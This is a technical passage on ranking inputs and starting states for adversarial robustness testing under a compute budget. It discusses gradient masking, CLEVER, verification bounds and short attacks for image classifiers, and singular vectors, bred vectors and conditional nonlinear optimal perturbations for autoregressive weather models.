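Under gradient masking, failures exist near an input, but the gradient there does little to help find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven defences presented at one conference that year relied on designs that made gradients useless to an attacker. Masking can also arise by accident.

One cause is saturation, the rounding of a probability to exactly 1. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found it in undefended networks that classify whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one 20-layer residual network, the loss gradient was exactly zero at all 1,000 clear test images they tried. Another image with a zero gradient had logits of 49.2 and −48.6. A loss-gradient score would give all these images the same value, so it could not rank them.

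The same problem made their attacks look weak. Against a residual network trained on harder examples, an attack based on the cross-entropy loss left a robust accuracy of 17% at ε = 4/255 and 65% at ε = 16/255. Any change allowed at the smaller limit is also allowed at the larger one, so true robust accuracy can't rise with ε. The measured rise means the attack was failing. When Mahmood and colleagues based the attack on the gap between the logits instead, robust accuracy was zero at both limits.

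Higher numerical precision is a less dependable remedy. Yu and colleagues put the largest rounding error at 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁵² for 64-bit numbers. Switching to 64 bits would work for an input with a logit margin of 20, where the wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but not for the ballot image, whose margin is almost 98. The linear distance estimate doesn't have this problem.

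Linear scores can also mislead when a system includes non-differentiable steps, such as rounding pixel values or compressing an image before classifying it. Rounding is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The usual symptom is a zero gradient at every input. The tester can run the real rounding step on the forward pass and treat its output as equal to its input on the backward pass. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works when the step's output is close to its input.

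Some models add random noise on every run, so their gradients vary between runs. The noise makes gradients look longer than they are. If the true gradient has length 1 and the noise has length 3 in a roughly perpendicular direction, a single measurement has a length of about 3.2. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes the standard remedy of averaging many gradient samples. Averaging nine samples would reduce the measured length to about 1.4. The tester has to average the gradients before measuring the length, because averaging nine lengths would still give about 3.2.

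Averaging gradients helps an attack only to a limited extent. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, attacked a network that adds noise before every convolutional layer. Using ten gradient samples per step reduced its accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further samples helped less and less. A gradient-free attack also failed, because it follows the decision boundary, which the noise kept moving.

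Training can also make the loss surface jagged. Adversarial training trains a network on attacked inputs, and a faster version creates those inputs with only one gradient step. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) studied how this faster version can suddenly collapse, so that the network still resists the one-step attack but its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero. In one collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255, accuracy under the one-step attack fell sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. The network had learned to classify correctly in the narrow areas that the training attack reached, leaving failures in between. Several small steps can find failures that a single large step jumps over.

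### Crossing into another linear region

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Croce and Hein point out that such a network is made of linear pieces, so linearisation is exact near the input. It stops being exact when the perturbation switches a unit on or off.

Suppose an input has a logit margin of 0.4, and the margin falls with a slope of 0.2 for the first 0.05 units of perturbation, then with a slope of 1.5. The linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is 2, but the true distance is 0.31. The second derivative doesn't reveal the error, because it is zero on both sides of the change in slope. A very short test step doesn't reveal it either, because it stays inside the first region, where the linear prediction is exact.

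A test step of 0.1 does cross the change. Fitting a quadratic to the result, as for input C, gives a distance of 0.23, which is too low but much closer to 0.31 than the original estimate of 2. Test steps should therefore be about as long as the perturbations that matter, which is usually about ε.

### Checks to run on a sample

The first two checks share the same calculations, which take two forward and two backward passes per input:

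```
for each input x in a random sample:
    h  = gradient of the logit gap at x
    d  = change of size eps that lowers the linearised gap most
    h2 = gradient of the logit gap at x + d
    predicted = -(h · d)
    actual    = gap(x) - gap(x + d)
    record actual / predicted
    record cosine(h, h2) and dual_norm(h2) / dual_norm(h)
```

All three recorded numbers equal 1 if the model is linear over the step. The cosine measures whether the two gradients point the same way. Teymourian and colleagues compute a similar cosine during training, using the loss, and it began to fall about 50 batches before the network's collapse showed up in its accuracy. They proved that for small steps, only curvature that changes the gradient's direction affects the cosine, so it misses changes in the gradient's size. If input C's gradient keeps the same direction but grows from 0.2 to 1.0 over a step of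 0.1, the cosine stays at 1, but the norm ratio is 5 and the gap falls by three times the predicted amount.

Comparing slopes in random directions is less informative. *DRIFT* (2025) checked a defended ImageNet classifier by comparing the slope implied by the gradient with the slope measured between two nearby points. Using ten random directions per image and steps no longer than 0.01, it found mismatches of mostly 0.001 to 0.01. But the median gradient norm was about 1.7, and an ImageNet input typically has 150,528 values, so the slope in a random direction would be only about 0.004. An absolute error of 0.001 to 0.01 would not be small by comparison. A tester should divide the mismatch by the slope and include the attack direction among those tested.

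The third check compares a gradient attack with one that uses no gradients. If the gradient-free attack finds more failures, the gradients are probably misleading, since an attack with more information should do at least as well. A common choice is SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the model's outputs at randomly perturbed points. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran SPSA and several other checks on CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows some of the results at ε = 8/255. The linearisation error is the difference between the predicted and actual logit after a perturbation, divided by the actual logit, and the cosine compares the directions of a one-step and a ten-step attack:

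| Training method | Linearisation error | Cosine | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, SPSA | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 | 0.06 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD attacks, ε = 8/255 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 35% | 29.5% | 39% | 27.5% |
| One-step attacks, ε = 16/255 | 11.3 | 0.07 | 77% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Gradient clipping | 4.6 | 0.12 | 54% | 11.5% | 41% | 0% |
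| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 2.0 | 0.48 | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67% | 39% |

SPSA did not clearly expose any of the last three networks, all of which Gomes identified as masking their gradients. On Feature Scatter, SPSA lowered accuracy by only half a point more than PGD, while AutoAttack lowered it by a further 28 points. The cosine was more useful there, since most of the published defences without masking scored between 0.65 and 0.77. For the network trained on one-step attacks, the drop from 77% accuracy under a one-step attack to 0% under PGD revealed the masking.

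Masked and ordinary networks can both have a cosine close to zero, so the cosine doesn't reliably distinguish them. This may not matter much for ranking, since a gradient that points the wrong way over a distance of ε is a poor basis for a score whatever the cause. But PGD succeeded against the ordinary network on every image at 8/255, so its boundaries must be closer than that. The tester should repeat the check with a smaller step, around the size of the estimated margins. Gomes also warns that typical values differ between network designs, so a tester needs a reliable network of the same design for comparison.

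SPSA is also slow. Gomes used 256 random samples in each of 15 steps, or 3,840 per image, so it is suitable only for a small sample of inputs. Using fewer samples weakens the attack and makes the check less convincing. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used 16 or 32 samples to estimate each gradient. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model tested except the Laplace RFC, and the paper concludes that the others do not mask their gradients. The warning about the Laplace RFC is more informative than the results for the other models, because SPSA with so few samples could easily be weaker than PGD even on a model that masks its gradients.

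Passing every check does not prove that a network is free of gradient obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that five widely used warning signs do not cover all cases and cannot serve as a conclusive test. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

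### How far the linear approximation holds

Gomes's results suggest that linear scores should be more accurate on networks trained against multi-step attacks than on ordinary ones. At 8/255, the linearisation error was 0.4 for the PGD-trained network and about 0.1 for several published defences, compared with about 4 or 5 for ordinary networks. These averages can be unstable because the error becomes huge whenever the actual logit is close to zero. But the difference is large, and it agrees with Roth and colleagues' earlier finding that growth changes less around an input in networks trained to resist attack.

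*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) gives a rough idea of the range where linear approximations work. Johnson and Rim trained networks on perturbations computed from a linearised model. These networks were as robust as ones trained with three-step PGD up to a relative Euclidean size of 0.02 (a perturbation 2% as long as the input), but matched 40-step training only up to 0.012, and did worse beyond those limits. For comparison, changing every value of a typical CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a relative size of about 0.06. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how well linearised perturbations work for training, not how accurately they predict distances for single inputs.

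Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the gradient and curvature of the output confidence tend to be larger at adversarial examples than at the original images. If slopes generally steepen on the way to the boundary, linear estimates of the distance to it will tend to be too high, as Mouton found on CIFAR-10. But output probabilities steepen near a boundary even when the logits are perfectly linear, so their finding is weak evidence about a logit-based score.

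A tester can measure the range over which a linear score is accurate by plotting the actual and predicted falls in the logit gap against step size. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses a similar measure, based on the mean squared error between two such curves. A linear score has little justification for perturbations larger than the step size at which the curves separate.

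### CLEVER: sampling gradients around the input

If the slope at the input is unrepresentative, an obvious response is to measure it at many points nearby. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed a score called CLEVER that does this. It estimates the local Lipschitz constant of the logit gap, which is the fastest rate at which the gap can change anywhere within a radius R of the input. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) equates this constant with the largest dual norm that the gradient reaches in the region, the same quantity that Hein and Andriushchenko used for their guaranteed distance. CLEVER replaces the true constant with an estimate:

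1. Pick 1,024 random points within R of the input, compute the gradient norm of the gap at each and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the maxima. The upper end is the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the gap by this estimate. If the result is larger than R, use R instead.

The fitting step is needed because random points will rarely include the steepest one. In extreme value theory, the maxima of large samples can converge to only three families of distributions. One of these, the reverse Weibull, suits a quantity with an upper limit, and fitting it lets the estimate exceed the largest gradient in the sample.

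CLEVER needs 512,000 gradients for each rival class, so the tester's whole budget of 500,000 would not be enough to score one input. CLEVER also caps scores at the radius R because, according to the documentation for the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the estimated constant may not apply outside that radius. Inputs that reach the cap are tied and can't be ranked against each other, so R should be larger than ε.

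Even an exact Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee a better order. For the toy classifier, we can calculate the largest gradient within a radius of 1 under the maximum norm:

| Point | Linear distance estimate | Gap divided by largest gradient | True input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Q | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| R | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

The new score is a valid lower bound on the true margin. But it ranks Q ahead of P, so one of the three pairs is still in the wrong order. The score is calculated as if the slope were at its steepest at every step of the attack, which is less accurate for some inputs than for others.

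Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with the distances found by attacks. A CLEVER score above the attack's distance must be an overestimate. Under the Euclidean norm, CLEVER overestimated the distance for 15% to 25% of images on one ImageNet network, Inception-v3, depending on the target class, and for at most 4% on two other networks. The excess was usually small. The average score can also be far below the attack's average distance, at 0.072 compared with 0.195 for one CIFAR-10 network. These comparisons cover averages and individual overestimates, and don't show whether CLEVER ranks one network's inputs correctly.

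### The dispute over masking

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER, like attacks, fails when gradients are masked. The main counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network. With 255 steps per unit, the function only rounds inputs to 8-bit precision, so the network works as before and remains vulnerable. But the gradient is now zero almost everywhere, so the gradients CLEVER samples are almost certainly all zero. CLEVER then estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero and rates the network as highly robust.

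CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. The resulting function meets the theory's conditions, but narrowing the ramps can make the chance that any sample lands on one as small as desired. Rounding in a network's saturated units can have a similar effect. CLEVER's output doesn't show when this has happened, and Goodfellow concludes that its estimate of a bound is not itself a bound.

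Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argue that the score avoids saturation in the final layer because it uses logits, and that random sampling helps it escape small areas with misleading gradients. For staircases and similar steps, they use BPDA, which they tested on a 121-layer ImageNet network. Masking did not raise the average score for the runner-up class, which was 0.142 without any input transformation, 0.102 with colour depth reduced to three bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression. They also say that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network processes its inputs.

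The reply deals with a staircase that the tester knows about. It is less convincing on saturation, because Goodfellow was describing units inside the network, and using logits removes only the saturation at the output. Goodfellow had also accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if its user knows about the problem and can correct it, so the remaining disagreement is about masking that nobody has noticed.

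Masking is less dangerous for ranking when it affects every input equally, because all the scores hit the cap and the tester can see that something is wrong. If it affects only some inputs, they drop to the bottom of the queue with no obvious sign of a problem. A few random attacks on the lowest-ranked inputs would help catch this. The tester should also not report a CLEVER score as a guaranteed safe distance.

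### Adding curvature to CLEVER

Weng and colleagues also developed a second-order version. It combines the gap γ, the gradient norm b at the input and the largest curvature a within the radius:

distance = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a.

With γ = 0.4, b = 0.2 and a = 8, the formula gives 0.29, the same distance as for input C. It also gives the exact margins of P, Q and R, because the toy classifier is quadratic. It applies only to functions with continuous slopes, which rules out ReLU networks.

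To estimate a, the method uses power iteration to measure curvature at 20,000 random points. If each point needs ten rounds and each round takes about as long as two gradients, one rival class takes about as much computation as 400,000 gradients.

The extra term did not help consistently. The first-order and second-order scores are both meant to be lower bounds on the true margin, so a higher score is better as long as it stays below that margin. On a CIFAR-10 network with smooth units, the second-order score was higher for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but the first-order score was higher for 76% when the target was random. With the runner-up as target, both scores averaged around 0.025, about a quarter of the distance at which an attack succeeded. Quad-CLEVER, the score for pedestrian detectors described earlier, needs far less computation because it uses curvature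 only in the gradient direction.

### Bounds from verification tools

A verifier can give a guaranteed distance, and gradient masking can't mislead a verifier that doesn't use gradients. But Weng and colleagues noted in 2018 that exactly verifying one input to a network with a few hundred neurons could take hours, and Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that exact methods did not scale to large networks in common use.

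The simplest approximate method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network. This takes about as much computation as two forward passes, but the limits can be very loose. For the toy classifier, the method guarantees distances of 0.27 at P, 0.11 at Q and 0.09 at R, although the true margins are all above 0.5. These distances are so small because the method lets x₁ be low when calculating one logit and high when calculating the other. The resulting order again puts Q ahead of P.

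Such bounds are better for removing inputs from the queue than for ordering it. If an input's guaranteed distance is greater than ε, no attack within ε can succeed, so the tester can skip that input. At ε = 0.2, the tester could skip P but would still have to attack Q and R.

### A few attack steps as a score

A short attack accounts for the model's curvature and region changes because it computes a new gradient after every step. The tester can run three PGD steps at the chosen ε, using the logit gap instead of the loss, and record the smallest gap reached. If the gap falls below zero, the attack has found a failure and the input needs no further testing. The tester ranks the remaining inputs by their recorded gaps, smallest first.

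The table compares the costs for one rival class, treating a forward and a backward pass as equal. The last column expresses the cost of scoring 10,000 inputs as a number of 1,000-gradient attacks:

| Score | Passes per input | Equivalent full attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear distance estimate | 1 forward, 1 backward | 10 |
| Interval bound at one ε | About 2 forward | About 10 |
| Linear estimate with curvature correction | 2 forward, 1 backward | 15 |
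| Three PGD steps and a final check | 4 forward, 3 backward | 35 |
| Ten FAB steps and a final search | 23 forward, 10 backward | 165 |
| Second-order CLEVER, ten rounds per point | About 400,000 of each | 4 million |
| CLEVER | 512,000 of each | 5.1 million |

The three-step attack can easily find more failures than the full attacks it replaces. It uses up 35 of the tester's 500 full attacks, which could have found at most 35 failures even with a perfect ranking. If 600 of the 10,000 inputs are vulnerable, the three-step attack needs to succeed on only 6% of those 600 to find 36 failures.

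FAB takes more computation per step than DeepFool but suits a tester who will report several values of ε. DeepFool is faster but can miss many failures. Across 30 combinations of network and perturbation limit under the maximum norm, Croce and Hein found that robust accuracy measured with DeepFool was on average 14.6 percentage points higher than with the best attack, and 78 points higher in the worst case. With FAB and ten restarts, it was on average 2 points higher than with the best attack. Running ten restarts is too slow for scoring every input, but the comparison shows how much the choice of search method matters when both methods use the same linearisation.

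Short attacks can still fail where gradients mislead. The network that Gomes trained on one-step attacks was 71% accurate on unaltered images, 77% accurate under a one-step attack, and 0% accurate under PGD with 25 steps. Against Feature Scatter, even 25 steps missed many failures. A tester who sees warning signs like these should use part of the budget to attack randomly chosen inputs with several kinds of attack, because the inputs that a masked score ranks as safest may be just as vulnerable as the rest.

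## Finding the starting states whose errors grow fastest

Many models are autoregressive, meaning they run forward in time by feeding each output back in as the next input. A learned weather model, for example, predicts conditions a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one. The tester chooses which starting states to attack, and a failure may appear only after many steps, once a small initial error has grown.

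### Multiplying the Jacobians

Let f be one step of the model and J₀ its Jacobian at the starting state. A small error δ becomes about J₀δ after one step. The next step has its own Jacobian, J₁, at the state the model has reached by then, so the error becomes J₁J₀δ. After T steps it is about Mδ, where

M = J_{T−1} … J₁J₀.

This is the same product as for a classifier's layers, except that every step now uses the same function at a different state.

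The model x → 4x(1 − x) has only one variable, so its Jacobian is the slope, 4 − 8x. Starting from 0.1, the model moves to 0.36 and then to 0.92. The slopes at these three states are 3.2, 1.12 and −3.37, and their product is −12.1. A starting error of 0.001 should therefore become about −0.0121 after three steps. Running the model from 0.101 gives an actual error of −0.0120.

### Singular vectors

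With several variables, growth again depends on the error's direction, and the square of the growth factor is

‖Mδ‖² / ‖δ‖² = δᵀMᵀMδ / δᵀδ.

The largest squared growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of MᵀM, so the largest growth factor is the square root of that eigenvalue. The initial error that grows most is the matching eigenvector, which is also the leading right singular vector of M.

Power iteration finds this vector as it did for a classifier's layers, but each round now runs forwards and then backwards through the time steps:

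```
v = random perturbation of length 1
repeat about ten times:
    u = v
    for t = 0 up to T-1:    u = J[t] u              # forward product, gives Mv
    growth = length(u)
    for t = T-1 down to 0:  u = transpose(J[t]) u   # reverse product, gives MᵀMv
    v = u / length(u)
```

Weather forecasters traditionally had to write and maintain two extra programs to compute these products, a tangent linear model for the forward product and an adjoint model for the reverse product. Neural network software can compute both products automatically. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) computes reverse derivatives this way through repeated steps of GraphCast, a learned weather model. Computing the reverse product requires the states from the forward run, so long runs can take a lot of memory.

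### The chosen period can reverse the order

Suppose that near one starting state, every step has the Jacobian with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so in the long run errors shrink by about half at every step, but an error in the second variable can grow first because each step adds 4 times that error to the first variable. An error along the leading singular vector for one step, (0.12, 0.99), becomes (4.03, 0.50), which is 4.06 times as large.

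After T steps, M has rows (1, 8T) and (0, 1), all multiplied by 0.5ᵀ, where T is an exponent. The 8T grows steadily, but halving at every step eventually outweighs it. The table compares this state with another where every error grows by 10% per step:

| Number of steps | Largest growth, first state | Largest growth, second state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.06 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 4.02 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.61 |
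| 10 | 0.08 | 2.59 |

The first state ranks higher over one or two steps, and the second ranks higher over five or ten. Eigenvalues alone would rank the second state higher over every period. A tester who cares only about the final state should measure growth over the full run. If a failure at any step counts, measuring growth only at step ten would miss the early error growth from the first state.

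The choice of period can also matter less than this. Gilmour, Smith and Buizza (2001), in *Linear Regime Duration*, computed singular vectors for 24 and 48 hours from the same starting weather. Over 48 hours, the leading 24-hour vector grew by a factor of 12.2 and the leading 48-hour vector by 12.5, so a search using either period would have found a fast-growing error. That comparison covers one starting state and doesn't show whether several states would rank in the same order under both periods.

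### Norms at the start and the end

Growth is the ratio of an error's final size to its starting size, and the tester can use a different norm for each. If the starting norm is ‖Wδ‖ and the final norm is ‖Vδ‖, the largest growth is the largest singular value of VMW⁻¹. The starting norm should reflect which errors are plausible or permitted, and the final norm should reflect which effects matter.

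Either choice can change the order of the states. Suppose errors in the second variable are typically a tenth as large as those in the first, so the tester gives them ten times the weight in the starting norm. The one-step growth at the first state falls from 4.06 to 0.64, while growth at the second state stays at 1.10, so the second state now ranks first. The order also reverses if the tester keeps the original starting norm but measures only the second variable's error at the end. Growth is then 0.50 at the first state and 1.10 at the second.

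Errors in physical variables with different units need a common scale. In *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, Winkler and Denhard (2025) use an energy formula in which a temperature error of 1°C counts as much as a wind error of about 1.9 metres per second. They point out that energy is not strictly a norm, because doubling an error quadruples its energy. Doubling an energy limit therefore allows a perturbation only 41% larger.

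The two norms can also cover different regions. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (Pu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) allows starting errors across most of the western North Pacific but measures their effect only in a 10-degree square around a tropical cyclone's predicted position.

### Bred vectors

Breeding looks for fast-growing errors by running the model repeatedly, without derivatives. Kalnay, Corazza and Cai, in *Are Bred Vectors the Same as Lyapunov Vectors?*, give the steps:

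1. Add an arbitrary perturbation of a chosen size to a state.
2. Run the model from the perturbed and unperturbed states for one cycle, and subtract one result from the other.
3. Rescale the difference to the original size, add it to the state the unperturbed run has reached, and repeat from step 2.

The result is a bred vector. In weather models, the perturbation takes about three to five days to settle into the patterns behind large mid-latitude storms. A variant runs the model with a positive and a negative perturbation and takes half the difference between the results, which cancels some of the nonlinear error.

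The perturbation's size determines which kinds of growth breeding finds. Kalnay and colleagues describe a weather model in which errors of 1 to 10 metres in the height of a pressure surface grew by a factor of about 1.5 per day. Errors of about 1 centimetre grew ten times faster, mainly through tropical convection. But they stop growing while they are still too small to affect the forecast much. Singular vectors can pick up this irrelevant growth because they are computed for infinitely small errors. A red-teamer should breed with perturbations about as large as ε.

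Kalnay and colleagues also report that bred vectors do not depend on the norm. But according to *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability with transition to turbulence* (2014), breeding finds the errors that have just grown fastest, which may not be the ones that grow fastest next.

In the matrix example, ten cycles of breeding turn an initial error of (0, 1) to point along (80, 1). That error shrinks to 0.55 times its size in the next step, while another error at the same state would grow by a factor of 4.06. Ranking states by bred growth would therefore put this one near the bottom.

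Toth and Kalnay (1995) describe bred vectors as estimates of the fastest sustainable growth and singular vectors as estimates of the fastest transient growth. They argue that singular vectors are less likely to appear among the errors in real weather measurements. This is a reason to prefer bred vectors when testing for natural errors, but an attacker can deliberately choose an unlikely perturbation.

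### Arnoldi singular vectors

Arnoldi singular vectors also need only repeated model runs, but they look ahead from the starting state. Winkler and Denhard build them as follows:

1. Choose a random direction of length 1, perturb the starting state by a small amount h in that direction, and run the model for the chosen period.
2. Subtract the unperturbed run and divide by h.
3. Record how much of the result lies along each direction tried so far, and remove those parts.
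4. Rescale what is left to length 1 and use it as the next direction.
5. After m runs, arrange the recorded numbers in an m × m matrix and find its leading singular vector, which gives the best combination of the directions tried.

Winkler and Denhard perturbed about 13 million variables in a weather model, using 96 perturbed runs per starting state in 12 rounds of eight parallel runs. To choose the perturbation size h, they recommend measuring the distance between two nearby model states, such as two short forecasts with different lead times, and multiplying it by 0.1 to 0.6. If the resulting perturbations don't grow from the start, h is probably too large.

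Better starting directions can save many runs. In the shallow-water model of Winkler and colleagues, 12 runs starting from random directions reached 19% of the growth score of the full calculation. Starting from differences between past states of the same run raised that share to 73%.

The method can badly underestimate growth that points outside the directions already tried. In the matrix example, a first direction of (0, 1) produces (4, 0.5), but the recorded matrix contains only 0.5, the part along the original direction. A second run corrects this. If the first direction is instead (1, 0), the result is (0.5, 0), which lies entirely along the original direction, so the method has no new direction to try and stops with an estimated growth of 0.5.

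Winkler and colleagues proved an error bound that is tightest for normal matrices, those for which MᵀM = MMᵀ. They measured departure from normality as the size of MᵀM − MMᵀ divided by the size of M, which was below 0.1 in both of their test systems. It is 3.9 for the matrix example. Running the model once more from the final perturbation and measuring the growth directly rules out an overestimate. Starting again from other random directions helps catch an underestimate.

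### Conditional nonlinear optimal perturbations

Singular vectors assume that errors stay small enough for linearisation to work. Mu, Duan and Wang (2003), in *Conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation and its applications*, remove that assumption. If F is the full model run for T steps, they look for the perturbation δ that maximises

‖F(x₀ + δ) − F(x₀)‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The solution is the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP). Pu and colleagues find it by repeating four steps:

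1. Run the model with and without the current perturbation, starting from a random one.
2. Measure the difference at the end of the run.
3. Use reverse derivatives to find how that measure changes with the starting perturbation.
4. Move the perturbation in the direction that increases the difference, and pull it back within the size limit if necessary.

They repeat this 200 times. The procedure is very similar to PGD, but it maximises the change in a whole run instead of a classifier's loss. It can also stop at a perturbation that is the best only among its neighbours, so the tester should try several starting points.

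A mistake in the derivative code would spoil the search. *Nonlinear non-modal stability and minimal perturbations in electroconvection driven by unipolar injection* (2026) checks for mistakes with a Taylor test, which compares the predicted and actual effects of a small change. If the code is correct, halving the change should cut the difference between the two effects to about a quarter.

Mu and colleagues compared CNOPs with singular vectors in a two-variable model of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Over 12 months, the two pointed in almost the same direction when ε was very small, but their directions differed by about 21 degrees at ε = 0.20. A CNOP of size 0.10 led to an El Niño, but a singular vector of the same size did not.

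The opposite event, La Niña, required a CNOP of size 0.12. Linear growth is the same for a perturbation and its negative, so singular vectors can't show that one event is easier to trigger than the other. Mu and colleagues also tried many random perturbations, and none had a larger effect than the CNOPs. This is good evidence with two variables, but would be much weaker with millions.

A single CNOP shows only one way a run can go wrong. *A Synergistic Approach* (2026) finds several CNOPs by requiring each new perturbation to be at right angles to all earlier ones.

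### Turning growth into a testing priority

Growth alone leaves out the distance from failure, and the error may affect only unimportant variables. A better score starts from the output that defines failure. Let m be the distance between that output and its failure threshold in the unperturbed run, and let s be the output's sensitivity, the dual norm of its gradient with respect to the starting state. The estimated size of the smallest starting error that causes a failure is

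d = m / s.

This is the linear distance estimate applied to a whole run, and the tester first attacks the starting states with the smallest estimates. Mu and colleagues list a closely related task, finding the maximum allowable error in the starting values, among the standard problems in predicting weather and climate.

Suppose a model predicts the temperature of a machine that fails at 100°C:

| Starting state | Predicted temperature | Distance to threshold | Largest growth of any error | Sensitivity of temperature | Estimated smallest failing error |
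|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 50 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 98 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 1.5 |

Ranking by growth gives A, C, B, and ranking by distance to the threshold gives B, A, C. The combined score gives C, B, A. Errors grow most at A, but they have little effect on the temperature. C starts furthest from the threshold, but its temperature is so sensitive that it needs the smallest error to fail.

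If the machine can fail at any step, the tester should calculate d at each step and use the smallest value. This takes one pass per step with reverse derivatives, or one pass per starting variable with forward derivatives, since each forward pass covers every step. Forward derivatives are therefore faster when the starting state has only a few variables.

Some outputs have no useful derivative. Pu and colleagues wanted to know how far a cyclone's track could shift, but their software couldn't differentiate the cyclone's position directly, so they maximised the change in energy around the cyclone instead. A tester who uses a substitute like this should still judge failures by the original criterion.

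### What each score costs

The table treats a model run and a forward or reverse derivative product over the same period as equal in cost. The last column again gives the cost of scoring 10,000 candidates as a number of 1,000-gradient attacks:

| Score | Calculations per starting state | Equivalent full attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bred vector, for successive states on a recorded run | 1 perturbed run | 5 |
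| Distance divided by sensitivity | 1 run, 1 reverse product | 10 |
| Bred vector, ten cycles for each state | 20 runs | 100 |
| Singular vector, ten rounds | 1 run, 10 forward and 10 reverse products | 105 |
| Arnoldi singular vector, 96 directions | 97 runs | 485 |
| CNOP, 200 rounds | About 200 runs and 200 reverse products | 2,000 |

With a budget of 500 attacks, computing Arnoldi scores would leave enough for only 15, and computing CNOPs would take four times the whole budget. Both are more useful for attacking a short list of starting states than for choosing that list. Breeding takes the least computation when the starting states follow one another on a single run, because each cycle provides the perturbation for the next. Unrelated starting states each need their own breeding cycles, and the tester needs earlier states to start those cycles from.

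Distance divided by sensitivity is the natural first score to try when derivatives are available, because it takes about a tenth as much computation as a singular vector and measures the output that matters.

### The paired-perturbation test

Scores based on linear growth are unreliable if the errors stop growing linearly before the run ends. Gilmour and colleagues test for this by running the model from x₀ + δ and x₀ − δ and subtracting the unperturbed run from each. If the two differences are d₊ and d₋, the test computes

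‖d₊ + d₋‖ / [(‖d₊‖ + ‖d₋‖) / 2].

In a linear model, the two perturbations have equal and opposite effects, so the ratio is 0. The ratio reaches its maximum of 2 when both perturbations have the same effect. The test needs only two extra runs and no derivatives.

For one step of x → 4x(1 − x) with a perturbation of 0.05, the results are:

| Starting state | Effect of +0.05 | Effect of −0.05 | Ratio |
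|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | +0.15 | −0.17 | 0.125 |
| x = 0.45 | +0.01 | −0.03 | 1 |

The high ratio at 0.45 suggests that the distance estimate there may be unreliable. The model moves from 0.45 to 0.99. Suppose it fails if the result drops below 0.965. The slope is 0.4, so the estimated smallest failing error is 0.025/0.4, or 0.063, but the actual figure is 0.044. At ε = 0.05, the estimate would wrongly label this starting state as safe.

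Gilmour and colleagues applied the test to more than 2,000 pairs of ECMWF forecasts, perturbed with singular vectors chosen for their growth over 48 hours. At 48 hours, the ratio averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.42 to 1.08. In American forecasts that used bred vectors, it averaged 0.47 after 24 hours. Forecasters had commonly assumed that such errors grew almost linearly for two or three days.

Gilmour and colleagues describe the ratio of 0.70 as a 70% error in the linear approximation. More precisely, it is the error from assuming that one run mirrors the other. The error in a linear prediction of either run can be half as large. At x = 0.45, for example, the ratio is 1, but each linear prediction is wrong by 0.01, half the average effect of 0.02.

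The result depends heavily on the perturbation's size. In a model of a rotating fluid experiment, Gilmour and colleagues found that the ratio was below 0.2 after five steps for more than 80% of starting states with small perturbations, but for fewer than 10% with perturbations ten times larger. The tester should therefore use perturbations of size ε, preferably in the direction that is most harmful according to the score.

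How linear a forecast looks also depends on the norm. Among the norms that Gilmour and colleagues tried, forecasts looked most linear when measured by the height of a pressure surface and least linear when measured by total energy. The linearity test should therefore use the same final norm as the score.

A nonlinear model can also have a low ratio. The model x → x³ has zero slope at x = 0, so linearisation predicts that a small error will vanish. Perturbations of +0.5 and −0.5 produce effects of +0.125 and −0.125, which cancel and give a ratio of 0. Comparing the size of each effect with the linear prediction reveals the nonlinearity. If either check fails, a few steps of the CNOP search would give a more reliable score than the linear estimate.

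## What sensitivity rankings show in weather models and physical surrogates

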